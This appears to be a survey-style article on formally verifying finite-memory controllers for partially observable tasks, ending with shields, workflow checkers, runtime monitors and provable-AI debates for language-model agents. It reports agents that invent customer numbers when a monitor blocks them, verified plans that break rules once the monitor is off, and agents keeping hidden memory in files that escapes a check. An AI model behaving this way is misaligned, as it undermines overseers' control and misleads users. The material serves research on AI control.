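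Such a test can measure whether people can follow a tree, but they may follow it without understanding it. The Ms. Pac-Man tree branches on conditions such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, where the features are numbers that a neural network computes from the image. A participant can compare the numbers and give the right answer without knowing what the features mean. These policies also have no memory, so the tests leave out what distinguishes a controller from a plain decision tree.

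How well a tree explains a policy also depends on the reader. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes an online experiment that compared trees, programs and text as explanations of a policy. When answers were weighted by confidence, experience in computer science improved people's scores more with trees than with text. A format that suits engineers may therefore be less helpful to other users.

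Two further experiments come closer to state machines. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how a group of agents coordinated. They did better with a new kind of summary than with graphs that resembled flowcharts, but showed only a limited preference for the summary, perhaps because flowcharts were familiar. The nodes of those graphs stood for situations in the world, not an agent's memory. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) used state machines, ten of them written by hand, but its ten participants never saw the machines' code.

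None of these experiments tests whether people understand a finite-memory controller. Siu and colleagues found the same gap in research on formal specifications, where none of 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable had tested this on people. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) likewise argues that its policies are readable because they are short programs, but leaves experiments with people to future work.

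A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could show people the same controller as a table, as a minimised graph and as a set of trees, then ask what the agent will do after a given history and whether it can ever enter an unsafe state. Some controllers should be faulty, since people tend to approve what they are shown. A model checker could supply the correct answers.

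## What can go wrong after a controller has passed its check?

A passed check shows that a controller meets a given specification in a given model of the world. If the model or the specification is wrong, the result may not hold where the agent actually runs. In the model of the corridor with three cues, each cue is right with probability 0.8, and the three-node controller takes the wrong arm with probability 0.104, below the permitted 0.12. If the true probability that a cue is right is 0.78, the risk is 0.124 and the controller should have failed the check.

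### Checking against many models

As described earlier, a designer who is unsure of the model can list several and plan for the worst of them. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues call such a list a *hidden-model POMDP* in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025). The models share their states, actions and observations but can differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. One of them is the true model. It stays the same throughout a run, and the agent doesn't know which one it is. Any controller can run in every model on the list, and its *worst-case value* is the lowest value it has in any of them:

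J(π) = minᵢ Vᵢ(π)

If the true world is on the list, the controller does at least this well on average.

In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a small grid while the wind sometimes pushes it south. A rock lies in one of three positions, and the agent can tell only whether the rock is in its current row. A controller optimised for one position hits the rock at least once, on average, for at least one of the other two positions. A two-node controller optimised for all three positions has at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting the rock in any of them.

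A designer can easily check three models one by one, but lists grow quickly when several details are uncertain at once. One of the paper's test problems has about 131,000 models. The models usually share most of their transitions, so PAYNT, the synthesis tool described earlier, merges the shared ones and then searches the list much as it searches a family of controllers. In this search, a hypothetical opponent chooses at each step which model's version of the next transition applies, and PAYNT splits the list when the opponent's choices don't all fit one model.

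Galesloot and colleagues use this to search for controllers with a good worst-case value. Their method, RFPG, repeats two steps:

1. PAYNT finds the model in which the current controller does worst.
2. The program calculates how each of the controller's probabilities affects its value in that model, then adjusts them all slightly to raise the value. It does this ten times before returning to the first step.

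Improving the controller in one model can make it worse in another, so the worst-case value sometimes falls from one round to the next. RFPG therefore keeps the best controller it has found, but doesn't guarantee that this controller is optimal.

In the experiments, a controller's worst-case value depended on which models were on the list. In an obstacle problem with 12,000 models, RFPG optimised one controller for ten randomly chosen models. Its worst-case value was −149 among those ten but −220 among all 12,000. Optimising for the full list gave a worst-case value of −206. On the problem with 131,000 models, the other methods could handle only ten models at a time, and the best of them reached 64 per cent of RFPG's value. On two of the three shorter lists, however, one of these methods did slightly better than RFPG.

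Even a long list of possible environments may leave out the real one. *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), Galesloot's summary on Robohub, also notes that the results come from simulated, discrete domains, while many real problems involve continuous quantities.

### Larger worlds

Lexpop trains a network and extracts a controller from it. Hudák and colleagues extended it to handle lists of models. After each extraction, PAYNT finds the model in which the controller does worst, and Lexpop adds that model to the network's training set. The table compares the worst-case values of RFPG's controllers with those of Lexpop's SIG controllers after an hour, with higher values better on every task.

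| Task | Models | States per model | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.24 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 12,000 | 380 | −205.05 | −218.29 |
| network | 140 | 4,000 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | −174.23 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228.42 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,113.79 | −86.86 |

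RFPG does better in the two smallest worlds, and Lexpop does far better in the largest. The search method is only part of the reason for the huge difference on moving_obstacles. RFPG's calculations go through every state, which was so slow on this task and the drone task that Hudák and colleagues had to limit RFPG to one-node controllers. Lexpop's controllers for moving_obstacles had about five nodes on average.

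On the drone task, training became unstable when the program added random models instead of the worst model each time, and the extracted controllers had much lower worst-case values.

### Robustness can take more memory

On avoid-large, the extracted controllers fell further behind the network as the network improved. To find out why, Hudák and colleagues trained another network to imitate the original, but let its memory hold any real numbers instead of one of a few nodes. It performed as well as the original, so the memory limit had caused the gap, not the imitation. This result covers one task and only the models used for training, but it suggests that a controller may need more memory to handle many models than to handle one.

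For example, suppose an agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers and sees after each pull whether it paid. In one model only the left lever pays, and in the other only the right. If the agent knows the model, one node is enough, because it can always pull the lever that pays. If it doesn't know the model, an agent with one node cannot remember which lever it just pulled, so it can't tell which lever paid. Whatever probabilities it uses, in the long run it wins at most half of its pulls in whichever model is worse for it. With two nodes, it can remember its last pull, repeat it if it paid and switch if it didn't, so it loses at most once.

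When a search finds no small policy that works in every model, Heck and colleagues' tool can sometimes show whether the size limit is the cause. It searches for a policy that passes the check in every model, and it can prove that no decision tree of a given size does.

### How much sensor error is too much?

Listing models requires some idea of what might be wrong. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, April 2026) instead presents a method for finding the largest sensor error, δ, that a given controller can tolerate without losing more value than the designer accepts. Every observation probability may differ from the model's by up to δ, in whatever combination does the most harm.

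In the corridor, δ is about 0.016. The three-node controller still meets its limit of 0.12 if each cue is right with probability 0.784, but not if that probability is 0.783.

A larger δ allows every disturbance that a smaller one does, so the worst-case value can only fall as δ grows. The program can therefore try the middle of the range, discard the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeat. For each δ it tries, it has to find the worst disturbance. There are two versions of this problem:

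- In the *sticky* version, the sensor has one fixed set of wrong probabilities.
- In the *non-sticky* version, the error can depend on everything that has happened so far.

The non-sticky version is easier to compute than the sticky one, although it sounds harder. Kraske and colleagues prove that a disturbance that depends on the whole history can do no more harm than one that depends only on the world state, the action and the controller's current node. The program can therefore choose the worst error separately for each pair of state and node, which takes polynomial time. In the sticky version, the same unknown probabilities apply at several nodes, so these choices affect one another, as they do in the search for a controller. No polynomial-time method exists for this version unless P = NP.

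An example with a rover shows the difference. The rover can take a short corridor or a longer, safe route. The corridor contains sand, which the rover can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. It measures their size first and then their texture. If the grains are in fact large and angular, the rover would get stuck, but it enters the sand if it measures the size correctly and then reads the texture as "smooth", or if it misreads the size as "small" and then reads the texture as "angular". A fixed sensor cannot make both texture readings more likely at once, but one whose errors depend on the rover's memory can. For a permitted loss of 10 per cent, δ is 0.108 in the sticky version and 0.101 in the non-sticky one.

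The non-sticky δ is never larger, so a designer can use it as a cautious estimate. The next table gives it for three standard problems: the tiger problem, one in which a rover uses a sensor to find out which of three rocks are worth sampling, and one in which a parent has to judge from a baby's crying whether it is hungry.

| Permitted loss of value | Tiger | Rocks | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
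| 25% | 0.015 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 45% | 0.026 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 85% | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The tiger controller is sensitive to small changes in how accurately the agent hears. If the agent hears correctly with probability 0.835 instead of 0.85, the controller loses a quarter of its value, because each mistake carries a penalty of 100. The rock controller can lose at most 35 per cent of its value, however bad its sensor is. Both controllers pass an ordinary check, which does not show this difference.

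The non-sticky method took 31 minutes on a chain with 1.5 million states, but the sticky method ran out of memory on a tiger problem with 14 states, whose sensor had ten unknown probabilities that mattered.

Both versions assume that an observation with probability zero in the model never occurs. A cracked lens or an unplugged cable may produce readings that the designer never considered, and the controller's table may have no row for them. The designer can add a "faulty reading" observation to the model and a safe action for it to the table, then check the controller again.

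### Memory outside the agent

A limit on an agent's internal memory does little to restrict what it can remember if it can store information in its surroundings. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling deliberately gave an agent this ability in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. Their agent has no internal memory, but it can set and clear a few external bits, which it sees along with its other observations.

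In one task, a cart has to fetch a load and bring it back. The cart cannot sense whether it is loaded while travelling, so a memoryless agent cannot reliably choose the right direction. With one bit of external memory, the cart can set the bit at the unloading place, clear it at the loading place, and use it to choose its direction between them. On a track with five places, the cart learned the shortest round trip, which takes nine steps, in most runs.

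Moving memory outside the agent leaves the check just as valid if the model includes the external bits. With L bits, the world has up to 2ᴸ times as many states, so the product chain is as large as it would be if the agent had an internal controller with 2ᴸ nodes.

If the model leaves the bits out, the check can fail in two ways. First, the agent may have more memory than the designer thinks. In the corridor, a one-node agent can do as well as a two-node controller if it carries a card that it can flip and look at. Its success rate is then 0.848, but a model without the card predicts 0.5. Second, the check may miss some of the controller's rules. If the card always shows its white side in the model, the checker never uses the table's rows for "black side up", so a dangerous rule in one of them would pass.

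A mark can hold much more than one bit, because its position also carries information. *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (2018) proves that an agent with a constant amount of memory can explore any connected network of n places in a polynomial number of steps if it has enough pebbles to drop and pick up. The number of pebbles it needs grows only with log log n, which is about 5 when n is a billion. However, adding the pebbles to the model greatly increases the number of states. In a maze with 1,000 places, three identical pebbles raise it from 1,000 to more than 100 billion.

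An agent may not even need an action for writing. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), Martin, Mince and colleagues define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees the agent saw some other particular observation earlier. For example, a reader who finds a folded page corner knows that the page was once unfolded. They prove that any history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing any information about what comes next.

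They also tested whether learning agents benefit from such traces. An agent had to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, seeing only the cells around it. When the shortest path was visible on the floor, a simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights did without the path. Without the path, these learners couldn't reach the goal with fewer than 256 weights.

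In the experiment most relevant to verification, the agent left a fading trail wherever it went and received no reward for making or following it. A learner with 256 weights and a trail still did at least as well as a larger one without a trail, though the evidence was weaker at the next size up. A designer therefore cannot rule out external memory just by not rewarding the agent for creating or using it. The results don't show how many memory nodes a trail can replace, because Martin and colleagues measure memory by the number of weights, and their agents act only on what they currently see.

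The designer therefore has to identify what the agent can change and later observe, such as footprints, an open door or, for agents built on language models, notes in a file. Each of these should either be included in the model used for the check or be kept out of the agent's reach or sight.

### Opponents with more memory

A model usually describes the rest of the world by fixed probabilities, but other agents may adapt to the controller. In the earlier example, a guard with two memory nodes avoided all penalties by alternating between two sites, but a burglar who has watched for two nights knows which site the guard will visit next.

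Game theorists have asked how much more memory a player needs to exploit another. Suppose two players repeat a zero-sum game forever, and the payoff is the average per round. Before the first round each player picks a deterministic controller, possibly at random, and the opponent doesn't learn which one. The first player's controller has at most k nodes and the second player's has at most m, where m is at least k. Let v be the value of a single round, the expected payoff that each side can hold the other to by randomising. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) that the value of the repeated game approaches v if k grows without limit and

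(log m) / k → 0

In particular, m can be any fixed power of k. In the limit, an opponent with k¹⁰ nodes gains nothing from its extra memory.

A controller can lose badly to an exponentially larger opponent. In odds and evens, both players choose 0 or 1 in each round. One wins if the numbers match and the other wins if they differ, so each can expect to win half the rounds. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) proves that a single controller, whose number of nodes is 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n, beats every deterministic controller with n nodes in all but finitely many rounds. No controller with substantially fewer than 2ⁿ nodes can do this.

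Memory in bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, so an opponent with exponentially many nodes can still be small. To beat every controller with 20 bits of memory, an opponent needs a little over a million bits, or about 130 kilobytes. For a three-node controller, even Ben-Porath's older construction needs only 52,488 nodes, or 16 bits. His theorem doesn't protect such a small controller, because it only describes what happens as the number of nodes in the controller grows.

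If the opponent knows exactly which deterministic controller it faces, it can track the controller's current node and predict every move. This takes the same number of nodes as the controller has, so the opponent needs no extra memory.

Both results are about controllers that make no random choices once play begins. A one-node controller that tosses a fair coin in every round of odds and evens wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, however large. The guard can likewise toss a coin each night, so that the burglar guesses wrong half the time. But the tosses have to be unpredictable. A pseudorandom generator is deterministic, so an opponent who knows its internal state can predict its output.

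A designer can also check a controller against every possible opponent at once. In this model, the opponent chooses its actions freely, rather than with fixed probabilities, and sees both the world state and the controller's current node. Because the controller is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary, fully observed decision problem, and a model checker can compute in polynomial time the most harm the opponent can do. More memory wouldn't help the opponent, because the current state and node already contain everything relevant. Under this check, the burglar always succeeds against the alternating guard and succeeds half the time against the one with the coin. The result holds however much memory the opponent has, but it may be too pessimistic, since real opponents usually see less.

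### What the specification leaves out

A controller can meet its specification in a correct model and still be useless. Kraske and colleagues give the example of a factory that has to accept or reject parts, half of which are faulty. They compare two policies, one for a machine that measures correctly 99 per cent of the time and one for a machine that is correct 90 per cent of the time. Each policy accepts about one faulty part in a hundred on its own machine, and the second tolerates much more measurement error. But this comparison counts only the faulty parts accepted. By that measure, a one-node controller that rejects every part would be perfect, and no measurement error could affect it.

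Some controllers described earlier have similar gaps. The one-node agent almost always reaches its goal but takes thousands of steps, and the two-node corridor controller does worse on one side, which its average doesn't show.

Automatic search makes such gaps more dangerous because a search program stops at any controller that passes, even one that rejects everything. An engineer designing an inspection rule by hand would never consider that option. Useless controllers also tend to be small, so a tool that starts with one node and adds memory only when necessary, as PAYNT does, will try "always reject" before anything that uses the measurements.

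A designer can therefore begin by checking a few deliberately useless controllers, such as one that never moves or one that always rejects. If any of them passes, the specification needs another requirement, such as a limit on the share of good parts rejected. Once the program has built the product chain, it can also calculate many other quantities with little extra computation, such as how long the task takes, how often each outcome occurs and how the results differ between starting states. An unexpected result may reveal something the designer forgot to require.

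These calculations can reveal only what the model represents. If the model records a robot's position but not the condition of the floor, no specification can require the robot to leave the floor unscratched. The designer would first have to add the floor's condition to the model, and each patch recorded as scratched or unscratched doubles the number of states.

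## Could AI agents built on language models be limited this way?

An agent built on a language model acts by writing text. A program prompts the model, reads an action, such as a search or a payment, from its reply, carries the action out and adds the result to the next prompt. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, so everything the agent keeps from one step to the next is text. Some of this text is in the *context*, which the model reads before each reply, and the rest is in notes and files that the agent can open later.

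An agent built on a language model has finite memory, but far too much for a model checker. Text consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, a length of less than two pages. The largest product chains described earlier had a few million states. Even if the agent carried only one freely chosen token from step to step, it would have 100,000 memory nodes, and with two tokens it would have ten billion.

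A designer who wants a manageable product chain therefore has to replace the running text with a small, fixed set of fields. Suppose the program clears the context after every step and keeps only five yes-or-no answers and one choice from a list of ten. The agent then has 2⁵ × 10 = 320 memory nodes. The model can still write pages of reasoning within a step, as long as the program deletes them afterwards.

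Systems that limit an agent's context usually still leave it with far too much memory for its policy to be verifiable. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that builds engineering simulations. A finite-state machine tracks whether the agent is writing, checking or repairing a step. When the state changes, the program usually discards the conversation and builds a new context from the current step's plan and a list of what the simulation already contains. The context stayed bounded however long the work took, and 16 of 18 runs passed. But the records of earlier attempts stay on disk, where the agent can read them, so its total memory grows with the work.

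*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) sets a stricter limit for agents that adapt to new tasks as they act. Everything such an agent retains from its past must fit in a fixed number of bytes. But even one kilobyte allows 2⁸¹⁹² memory states.

### Checking a language model's decisions

The most direct test of the idea removes memory altogether. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, made models act on the current state alone and checked the result in Storm. Their method works as follows:

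1. A program describes the initial state and the rules of the task in words, and asks the model for an action.
2. It reads the action from the reply.
3. It looks up in the world model which states can follow and how probable each one is.
4. It repeats this for every new state until no new ones appear, then passes the finished chain to Storm.

The program builds only the part of the chain that the model's choices can reach. It does not inspect the model's internals, so the method does not depend on the model's size or design. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply.

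In the Frozen Lake task, an agent has to cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. In the other two, the agent has to drive a taxi without running out of fuel or trade shares without going bankrupt. The table gives the exact probability of failure for each model and for a small neural network trained by trial and error.

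| Policy | Falls into the water | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, an agent that moves at random falls in with probability 0.986, so four of the five models did hardly better than chance. Mistral never fell in, but its chain had only four states and ten transitions. The only policy that fits these numbers always chooses "up" in the top row, where the agent starts. The edge of the grid blocks that move, so the agent slides left and right along the edge forever and never reaches the goal, which the specification did not require. The taxi prompt did not mention passengers either, so a taxi that passed the fuel check might still not deliver any.

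These models were small even in 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so their failure rates are weak evidence of what a language model could achieve today. The lasting result is that a model checker can compute exact probabilities for a policy that a language model carries out.

Waiting for the model's replies takes up most of the checking time. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and checking its 17-state chain took over four hours. Checking the three other models with chains of that size took between 3 and 14 seconds.

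Gross and colleagues' method covers only memoryless, deterministic policies, but a designer could extend it to an agent whose memory is a short form. The program would call the model once for each combination of memory node and observation, and each call would return an action and a new form. The pursuit task described earlier has 158,000 observations, so three memory nodes would require up to 474,000 calls. At one second each, the calls would take five and a half days, or less than an hour and a half with 100 running in parallel.

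To keep the guarantee, the designer has to save the model's replies in a table and deploy the table. If the deployed agent calls the model again instead, the check no longer applies, because a new version of the model or a different seed may produce different replies.

Building a product chain for a randomised policy also requires the probability of each action, which the software that Gross and colleagues used did not provide. In *Bayesian Language Decision*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with three newer models that choose from a menu and return a probability for every option.

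The agent's input is a bigger obstacle, as it was for an agent with a camera, because an email of 100 tokens can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. The designer could use a separate classifier to sort messages into a few types, such as "refund request" and "complaint", and treat the classifier's mistakes as sensor noise. But an error rate measured on ordinary mail does not apply to messages written to fool the classifier.

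### What agents lose with less memory

Several experiments from 2026 show how agents perform when they can keep less text. Huang and colleagues varied how many recent actions and results a model could see in BabyAI, a grid world described in words. The model succeeded in 13.6 per cent of tasks when it could see none, 54.4 per cent with four, 60.0 per cent with eight and 59.2 per cent with twelve. A short window was therefore enough in this test, but the agent always had some memory outside the window, because a larger model periodically wrote a goal that stayed in the prompt.

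Limiting memory hurts performance more on longer tasks. *Learning What Not to Forget* (Lia and Mazumder, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps. Three of the agents in the table could keep at most 2,048 tokens of older history. The middle columns give the percentage of tasks completed.

| What the agent keeps | All tasks | Easy | Hard | Average steps |
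|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 44.0 | 57.9 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
| The most recent text | 34.5 | 59.6 | 17.5 | 30.6 |
| Passages picked by a small learned program | 41.1 | 73.7 | 14.3 | 21.8 |
| Summaries written by a language model | 26.2 | 57.9 | 4.8 | 33.5 |

On easy tasks, the restricted agents did at least as well as the agent that kept everything. On hard tasks, the best restricted agent completed little more than half as many as the agent that kept everything. Agents often need an exact piece of text from long ago, such as an access code they received when logging in. A recency window drops the code, and a summary may paraphrase it. In one task, the agent had to build a playlist from songs listed in a note. When it could see only recent text, it kept rereading the note and logging in again until it ran out of steps.

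*T1* (2026) reports a similar failure during training. A configuration error caused 98.3 per cent of attempts at a full summary to fail, which left the agents with a short fragment of their history. They repeated work they had already finished, and the average task grew from 22 turns to 30.

More memory can also make an agent worse. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that in household tasks described in text, inserting one to three failed actions into the history lowered the success rate by 4 to 9 percentage points, even though the state of the world was the same. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 34 combinations of model and task in which the model succeeded only when its own earlier replies were left out of the conversation, and 5 in which it succeeded only when they were included.

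The memory gap D(B) never grows with more memory, but it describes only the best policies. Real models do not always ignore information they do not need, so an agent's measured loss or gain depends on both how much memory it has and how well it uses it.

How the program chooses what to keep matters too. *StateComp* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compressed parts of the history once the agent no longer needed them in detail, which cut the number of tokens by 52 per cent without lowering performance. *ContextBudget* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that most methods did worse on search and browsing tasks as the budget shrank, but when an agent was trained to decide when and how much to compress, its performance fell less.

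All these limits are enormous by the standards of model checking. A budget of 2,048 tokens is about 34,000 bits, while the form with 320 possible values takes just over eight bits. The experiments therefore show that agents can often manage with less text, but they don't show how well agents would do with a memory small enough to check.

### Shields

A designer can also leave the model's memory unrestricted and limit a component around it. A *shield* is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if it could lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines shields for POMDPs with neural networks that learn by trial and error.

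The shield keeps track of the set of states the world could be in, given everything the agent has observed and done. Before the agent starts, a solver finds a collection of such sets from which some policy can meet the specification with certainty. While the agent runs, the shield permits an action only if every observation that could follow leads to a set in the collection.

If the specification is to avoid certain states, any agent that takes only actions the shield permits satisfies it. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent chooses among those actions, so it applies equally to a memoryless policy and a language model with a million tokens of context. The small, checkable memory is now in the shield, whose memory nodes are the sets of possible states. A world with 20 states has about a million such sets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial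 observability* (2025) notes that the model needed to build a shield is finite but exponential in size.

Building a shield also requires less knowledge of the world than building a product chain. As in almost-sure reachability, only the possible transitions matter, not their probabilities. If the specification only forbids certain states, the model may include transitions that never happen, which makes the shield more cautious than necessary but still safe. But if the model leaves out a transition that can happen, the guarantee fails.

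In Carr and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents stayed safe throughout training and often learned faster. Unshielded agents sometimes acted unsafely even after training, including those given the set of possible states as an extra input.

Ignoring probabilities makes a shield rigid. In the tiger problem, the agent may always have misheard, so the tiger could be behind either door however often the agent listens. A shield that must rule out any chance of meeting the tiger would never let the agent open a door. Such shields suit hazards that an agent can rule out completely, such as driving into a wall whose position it knows.

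A shield also cannot make an agent do anything useful. Carr and colleagues prove that a shielded agent will eventually reach its goal if it keeps trying every permitted action in each situation that recurs. A language model that repeats the same harmless action forever does not meet this condition. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) adds that a solver may find only part of the safe region, and the shield then also blocks some good policies.

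### Workflows and plans

Nobody has a complete list of possible transitions for an office or a shop, but many of the rules concern only the order of actions, such as a rule that a person must approve a payment before it goes out. Developers often organise an agent as a graph whose nodes are model calls, tool calls and human approvals, and a program can check this graph before the agent runs.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts the graph automatically from four common software frameworks. It translates each rule into a finite automaton and searches all reachable pairs of graph node and automaton state. These pairs form something like a product chain without probabilities, in which the language model might follow any arrow at any time. If no path through the graph breaks the rule, no reply from the model can break it, provided the software follows the graph.

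The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues wrote as test cases, 55 per cent failed a rule that required human approval, and 27 per cent had structural faults such as a step that led nowhere. Passing the check guarantees the order of steps, for example that a person sees an email before the agent sends it, but not their content, such as whether the email is true.

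*Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) builds the rules into the agent. The agent is a finite transition system in which the model makes only the choices that a set of LTL formulas leaves open. One formula ensures that the agent never uses its test data during training.

Fixed graphs do not suit every agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that checks before execution mostly require a finite workflow specified in advance, whereas most deployed agents plan as they go. Monitors that check each action as it comes can handle such agents, but they cover only one or a few steps ahead.

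*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. For each task, the language model writes a plan in a small formal language, as a graph of steps with conditions on its arrows. An automated prover then checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan cannot get stuck. In one example, an airline allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the passenger has not yet flown. The model's first plan checks the booking time but not whether the passenger has flown, so the prover rejects it and the model has to repair it. During execution, a monitor checks each tool call against the same rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent which steps remain open.

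He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks with four language models and recorded no violations. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, as percentages of tasks.

| Tasks | Soteria, completed without violations | Best alternative, completed without violations | No restrictions, completed with or without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 88.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
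| Retail | 90.4 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Files and documents | 18.6 | 11.6 | 30.2 |

On the airline and retail tasks, the restricted agent completed more work than the unrestricted one, even when the unrestricted agent was not penalized for violations. On the file and document tasks, which required longer procedures, the restricted agent completed much less.

The monitor ensures that there are no violations. When He and colleagues switched it off in the airline tasks, two smaller models committed 12 and 22 violations even though their plans had been verified. But the monitor enforces only the rules that someone has written down as formulas. Each set of tasks had between 24 and 41 formulas, and He and colleagues corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

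Blocking bad actions may achieve little if the agent has no good alternative. A review by Dantas and colleagues describes an experiment with two open models in which a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, they invented customer numbers and tried again. No one has replicated those figures. Another study in the review tested a system called Agent-C, which made the model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5 obeyed all the rules and completed 70.6 per cent of its tasks, up from 66.1.

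Finite machines can also be used to describe an agent without restricting it. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines from records of language-model agents' runs, and uses them to predict failures and stop unpromising runs early. ProbGuard, which Dantas and colleagues also review, learns a Markov chain from past runs and intervenes when a violation becomes too likely. It reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent in household tasks. As with a controller extracted from a network, checking such a machine does not guarantee what the agent itself will do.

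### The debate over provable AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that powerful AI should be built only if it provably satisfies human requirements, and that no other approach can guarantee control. As in the search for controllers, people would not have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a simple program can check it. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest using AI to work out what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a program can verify. This resembles extracting a controller from a recurrent network, but on a far larger scale.

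*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general framework with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. A POMDP, a PCTL formula and a model checker fit this description, but the framework does not require the AI to have a small memory.

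In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Gabriel Melo and colleagues argue for restricting how AI is designed, since Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for every program. They propose building AI from operations already proved safe and guaranteeing that it always halts. Halting alone does not make an agent safe, because it may do harm before it stops. It does not make checking practical either, since an agent that stops after 100 steps and reads 1,000 tokens at each can still have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different histories.

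Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to symbols and that the physical systems people worry about most are too complex to model accurately enough. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in software. Soteria's proofs assume that each tool behaves as described, and the program has to abort if a tool returns something else. A model that allows for more possible events makes a guarantee more robust but leaves the agent fewer permitted actions, as the tiger problem shows.

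The specification is another weak point. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were grammatically correct 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best specially trained model in the test reached 34.2 per cent. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are out of date. But better translation would still leave open what the specification should require. People can state exactly when an airline may cancel a booking, but they have no agreed formal definition of harm. Finding proofs looks like less of an obstacle, since one AI system in the review proved the correctness of 86 per cent of the programs in a standard test set.

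Another objection is that companies that accept the restrictions may lose business to those that do not, if restricted agents can do less. The AppWorld results give this some support, since the agent that kept its full history completed nearly twice as many hard tasks as any restricted one. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to make compliance hard to avoid by using hardware that runs only code accompanied by a proof. That would require chip makers and governments to cooperate.

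Restrictions are easier to justify where breaking a rule makes the work worthless. An airline gains nothing from an agent that completes 64 per cent of requests if it breaks the rules in some of them. With Soteria, the same model completed 88 per cent and broke none of the written rules, but each task cost 80 cents instead of 32.
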